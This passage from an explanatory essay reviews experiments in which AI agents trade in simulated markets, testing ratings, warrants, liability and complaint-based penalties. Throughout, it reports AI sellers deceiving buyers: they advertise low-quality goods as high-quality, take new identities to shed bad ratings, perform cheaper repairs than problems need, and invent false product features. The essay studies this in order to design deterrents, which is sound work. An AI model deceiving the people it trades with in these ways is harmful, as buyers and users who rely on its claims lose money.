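| High quality, honest | $8 | $4 | $12 | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honest | $3 | $2 | $4 | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $8 | $2 | $4 | $6 | −$4 |

Selling a low-quality product as high-quality earns $2 more than honestly selling a high-quality one. It also uses less of the seller's $18 production budget for each round, which pays for four high-quality products or nine low-quality ones. A seller can therefore earn $16 a round from four honest sales or $54 from nine dishonest ones.

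A buyer gains $4 if a claim of high quality is true and loses $4 if it is false, so buying makes sense only if more than half of such claims are true. If every seller lied, sensible buyers would stop buying anything advertised as high quality. Only honest low-quality sales would remain, each worth $2 to the buyer and seller combined instead of $8.

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a *warrant* to a claim, which is money that the seller stakes on the claim and forfeits if a buyer successfully challenges it. The warrant for a high-quality claim was $8. A lie that a buyer successfully challenges therefore earns 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2. If buyers challenge a fraction *p* of warranted lies, the average lie earns

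6(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 6 − 8*p*.

This is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale once *p* is above one quarter. (The production budget raises the bar. Nine warranted lies earn 54 − 72*p*, which drops below $16 only when buyers challenge more than 53% of them.)

A challenge costs the buyer $1 and wins $8 if the seller lied. Buyers in this market already know the true quality when they decide whether to challenge, so challenging a lie always gains them $7, which turns a $4 loss into a $3 gain. A buyer who only suspected a lie would still gain on average if the chance of being right were more than one in eight. An honest seller gets the stake back. Like penalties for false testimony, a warrant makes lying expensive, but here the victim collects the money and so has a reason to enforce the rule.

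### What the sellers did

The table shows averages over five runs of each version.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality products sold honestly | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality products sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low-quality products sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Buyers and sellers both did better with warrants. Most of the buyers' extra $709 came from the additional honestly described high-quality products, which were worth $594 to them. The drop in lies saved them another $127.

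Sellers seem to have lost few, if any, warrants. They reportedly made $84 in profit from the 14 remaining lies, the full $6 each, so those lies either carried no warrant or went unchallenged.

Incentives alone don't explain these results. The buyers could afford every product on offer and bought them all, with or without a warrant. A purely self-interested seller would have lied without a warrant in both versions and earned $6 every time. With ratings only, lies made up 13% of sales, so the sellers were far more honest than a purely self-interested seller would have been. The warrant may have worked partly through the instructions, which spelled out the penalty for a false warranted claim. The sellers' written reasoning also changed, from repairing damaged ratings to planning quality and advertising truthfully.

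Because everything sold, bad ratings didn't hurt sellers, and sellers weren't really competing with each other. The comparison therefore probably understates what ratings can achieve when buyers have to choose. The amount of lying also varied a lot between sets of runs, so the direction of the warrant's effect is more believable than its size. Lei and colleagues separately report about 132 false listings per run with ratings only, and fewer than ten when sellers could message each other.

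In the runs with messaging, the researchers posted a notice in the sellers' channel about higher platform fees, an urgent debt or a price war, to test whether bad news would make sellers lie. With warrants, lies fell from 7.4 to 0 per run when the notice was about fees and from 9.6 to 1.0 when it was about debt, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 when it was about a price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that a warrant protects buyers less when competition reduces the profit from honest sales. However, prices in the simulation stayed fixed, so the price-war notice did not change what sellers earned. The price-war results also varied widely between runs, so the weaker effect could be partly chance.

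### Where ratings fail

Ratings deter a seller from cheating only while the seller expects to need them. In every round of the ratings-only market, the researchers asked each seller to imagine that the market was about to close and delete its ratings. Every seller said each time that it would switch to low quality. The question was hypothetical and mentioned maximising profit, so the answers are weaker evidence than actual cheating would be. But the sellers did reason more about deception in the last three rounds, and people behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. A warrant avoids this problem because a seller can still lose it in the last round.

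Sellers can also escape bad ratings by starting over under a new name. When the researchers described a seller with many bad reviews, the GPT-4o sellers chose a new identity 63% of the time, and they used this option about 11 times per run.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) studied a used-car market in which twelve AI buyers chose among twelve sellers. One AI agent controlled several of the seller identities and advertised poor cars as better ones. When fewer than 30% of an identity's recent votes were positive, the agent replaced it with a new one.

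Honest sellers' ratings stayed near 100%, while those of the deceiver's identities fell to between 40% and 50%. Karten and colleagues conclude that buyers didn't use this gap systematically. Even so, buyers avoided most of the fraud. When the deceiver ran nine of the twelve sellers, it took only 10% to 17% of the revenue. Buyers also bought less overall, with purchase offers falling from about ten a round to six as the deceiver went from three identities to nine, a mild version of what Akerlof described. Telling buyers to check whether the price, description and rating were consistent with each other cut the deceiver's share by roughly 30% when it ran half of the sellers.

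### When people do the buying

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested warrants with 250 people over about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. According to Lei and colleagues, who took their warrant design from this team, language-model sellers turned to deceptive advertising when ratings were the only check on them. Warrants reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits.

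A working paper by the same team, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes an experiment in which people bought from seven scripted sellers. One seller was always honest, one always cheated, and one, the "politician", sold good products for two rounds and then bad ones. A warrant was associated with 0.31 more sales of a product per round, and each extra net positive rating with 0.16 more. On these figures, two extra net positive ratings were associated with about as many additional sales as a warrant, though the team describes warrants as nearly twice as effective as ratings.

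Buyers in this experiment were worse off with warrants than without them. A good product was worth 14 and cost 10, or 12 with a warrant, so the warrant halved the buyer's gain from an honest sale, from 4 to 2. If the claim was false, the buyer received a product worth 6 and could win back 8, for a gain of 6 − 12 + 8 = 2, minus a small challenge fee. A warrant therefore worked like insurance, replacing a gamble between gaining 4 and losing 4 with a fairly safe gain of 2, but buyers' money bought less, and sales fell by 11.4%. Some buyers also paid to challenge claims that were true. In the GPT-4o market, warranted products cost nothing extra, which helps explain why buyers did so well there.

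In both markets, a referee who never made mistakes settled every challenge. On a real platform, somebody would have to decide whether a coat was "high quality", and wrong decisions would take money from honest sellers or leave liars unpunished.

### Repairs that the buyer can't judge

A driver who hears a strange noise may not know, even after the repair, whether the car needed a new engine part or a tightened screw. Economists call services like car repair *credence goods*. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.1 sell such services to four other copies.

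Each buyer's car has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and the buyer doesn't know which. A major repair costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem, while a minor repair costs 2 and fixes only a small one. A working car is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who doesn't go to any seller gets 1.6. Sellers post a price for each repair, learn what the problem is, and then choose which repair to do and which price to charge.

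When the market ran for a single round, it collapsed because no buyer took the sellers' offer. Sellers without any stated goal asked for about 5 for the minor repair and 8 for the major one, and planned to do the minor repair and charge for the major one every time. A buyer would therefore pay 8 for a half chance of a repair worth 10, and could expect to lose 3.

Forcing sellers to charge for the repair they actually did should solve this, if buyers consider sellers' profits as well as their prices. At prices of 3 for the minor repair and 7 for the major one, a seller earns 1 on either and has no reason to choose the wrong one. The buyer gains 10 − 5 = 5 on average. If the seller charges only 6 for the major repair, it earns 1 on the minor repair and nothing on the major one, so it always does the minor one. The buyer then gains 5 − 3 = 2 on average, so a buyer who works this out will prefer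 the seller who charges 7.

The GPT-5.1 buyers didn't reason this way. When sellers charged about 4 for the minor repair and 7 for the major one, every buyer accepted, although the minor repair was more profitable for sellers and buyers could expect to gain only 1. Sellers told to maximise their own earnings charged about 5 and 9, which made the two repairs equally profitable, but no buyer accepted. The buyers were right to refuse, because these sellers often planned to cheat even though cheating earned them nothing extra.

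When sellers were liable for fixing the problem, every buyer entered the market, and buyers no longer needed to work out anyone's motives. Sellers still overcharged, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers.

In markets that lasted 16 rounds, sellers competed by cutting their prices, which buyers could see, and most buyers soon took part. The sellers continued to cheat on the repair. The table compares AI sellers that had no stated goal to people in a 2011 experiment that used nearly the same rules.

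| How often sellers did too little for a big problem | People | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can't see the repair or recognise sellers | 73% | 99.8% |
| Buyers can recognise sellers | 64% | 86.7% |
| Buyers can see the repair | 53% | 100% |
| Buyers can do both | 36% | 99.4% |

Letting buyers see the repair reduced this kind of cheating among people but not among the AI sellers. Buyers learned after each round what they had earned, so they could have left a seller who failed them, but they kept returning to cheap sellers.

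Erlei and Meub also found that letting buyers recognise sellers lowered total income in some markets and raised it in others, but the income figures are hard to interpret. When buyers couldn't recognise sellers, profit-seeking sellers and their buyers together earned about 15 a round, although they should average at most 12 if everyone gets the minor repair. Some markets may have had fewer big problems than others by chance.

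A line in the sellers' instructions made more difference than any of these rules except liability. Sellers told to care only about fairness, or only about both sides' total earnings, did too little for at most 13% of big problems. But in the markets where buyers couldn't see the repair, sellers told to care about total earnings lost money, so their owners would have had good reason to change the instruction.

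### Penalties based on complaints alone

A platform usually can't check whether a jacket is waterproof, but it can count complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty based only on those complaints. They tested it with four language models that wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues.

Even when the models were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. AI buyers shown the same product with and without one invented feature usually chose the false listing. The buyer model fooled least often chose it 80% of the time, and the others almost always did. The buyers couldn't check the features, so the longer listing looked better.

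After each round, the platform lowers the seller's rating by

*c*(1 + 3.6*r*) × max(0, *D* − 0.075),

where *D* is the share of buyers who complain, *r* is the seller's current rating from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall strength. About 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so the formula ignores complaint rates up to 7.5%. At a complaint rate of 17.5%, a seller with the lowest rating loses 0.10*c* and one with the highest loses 0.46*c*. The rule is harsher on trusted sellers because buyers check them less and so complain less often when deceived. The figure of 3.6 comes from an assumption about how much less often, which Yang and colleagues didn't measure.

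Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, which makes an allowance for mistaken complaints, but only 89% under the same rule without the allowance and 91% under a constant penalty. A platform can estimate the allowance from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as enough sellers are nearly honest. The method fails if deceived buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, which could easily happen with a claim such as "organic" that a buyer may never be able to check.

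The penalty protected buyers by reducing liars' sales, but by itself it barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when a drop in their rating also triggered a note with instructions to watch their rating and sales and reconsider their recent changes. The note didn't mention honesty. When the models kept this lesson in memory, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models, 17 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A general note sent at the same point had no effect.

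Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, since the models lied when lying had no penalty and stopped when it reduced their sales. But no group received the specific note without the penalty, so the note's wording alone might have stopped the lying. A platform also doesn't write its sellers' instructions. A seller trained on its sales, as other models were trained on audience approval, might learn from the penalty without a note, but this experiment involved no training.

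### When buyers have AI assistants

An assistant that reads the small print and cancels unwanted extras makes hidden charges less profitable. In the earlier hotel example, guests who didn't know about such charges subsidised those who did. If assistants help some customers avoid fees, sellers may raise the basic price, and customers without an assistant would then pay both the higher price and the fees.

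In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market with 200 AI renters and six AI sellers. Sellers charged about $70 a day, less than their cost of $80, and made up the difference with two fees. One was a refuelling fee of up to $15, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves. The other was for a preselected add-on of up to $12, which renters could cancel online before a deadline. Half of the renters received an AI assistant.

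Renters without an assistant opened the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant that could cancel for them raised the on-time cancellation rate to 97%, and one that could only give advice raised it to 93%. Most renters read the terms but failed to act on them, so reading wasn't the main obstacle.

Across 30 simulated markets, renters whose assistants could cancel saved $13.70 a day when sellers couldn't respond and $8.70 when sellers could change their prices and fees. Of that $8.70, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 came from days when the renter would otherwise have failed to book a car and paid $120 for taxis.

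Sellers raised the daily rate by $4.40, which recovered about 55% of the fee revenue they had lost. But they also lowered or dropped the fees, which helped renters without an assistant. Those renters paid 38 cents more a day, with a margin of error of 94 cents, while a simpler model without language models had predicted an increase of $3.60.

Sellers could hinder the assistants by requiring renters to cancel by phone, which cut the assistants' success rate to 13%. Few sellers did this, perhaps because they could earn a badge by listing both fees openly and not obstructing cancellation. Renters valued the badge at about $6.50, and on average 5.6 of the six sellers held it. This resembles the unravelling argument, in which a seller who doesn't disclose looks bad once most others have.

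In six of the markets, Huang and Xiao also let a pricing program set the fees. The program based the fees on how often renters had paid them, and the share of cases in which a seller charged none rose from 19% to 89%. Assistants then saved their users about half as much, because there were fewer fees to avoid.

The renters in this market read the terms more carefully than most people do. Tracking of real shoppers found that only 0.1% to 1% opened a software licence. When the AI sellers instead faced scripted renters who didn't read the terms, the sellers charged higher fees and half of them obstructed cancellation. In that version, renters without an assistant paid an estimated $5.60 more a day once others had one. The estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no effect, but these renters were the most like real people in how little they read.
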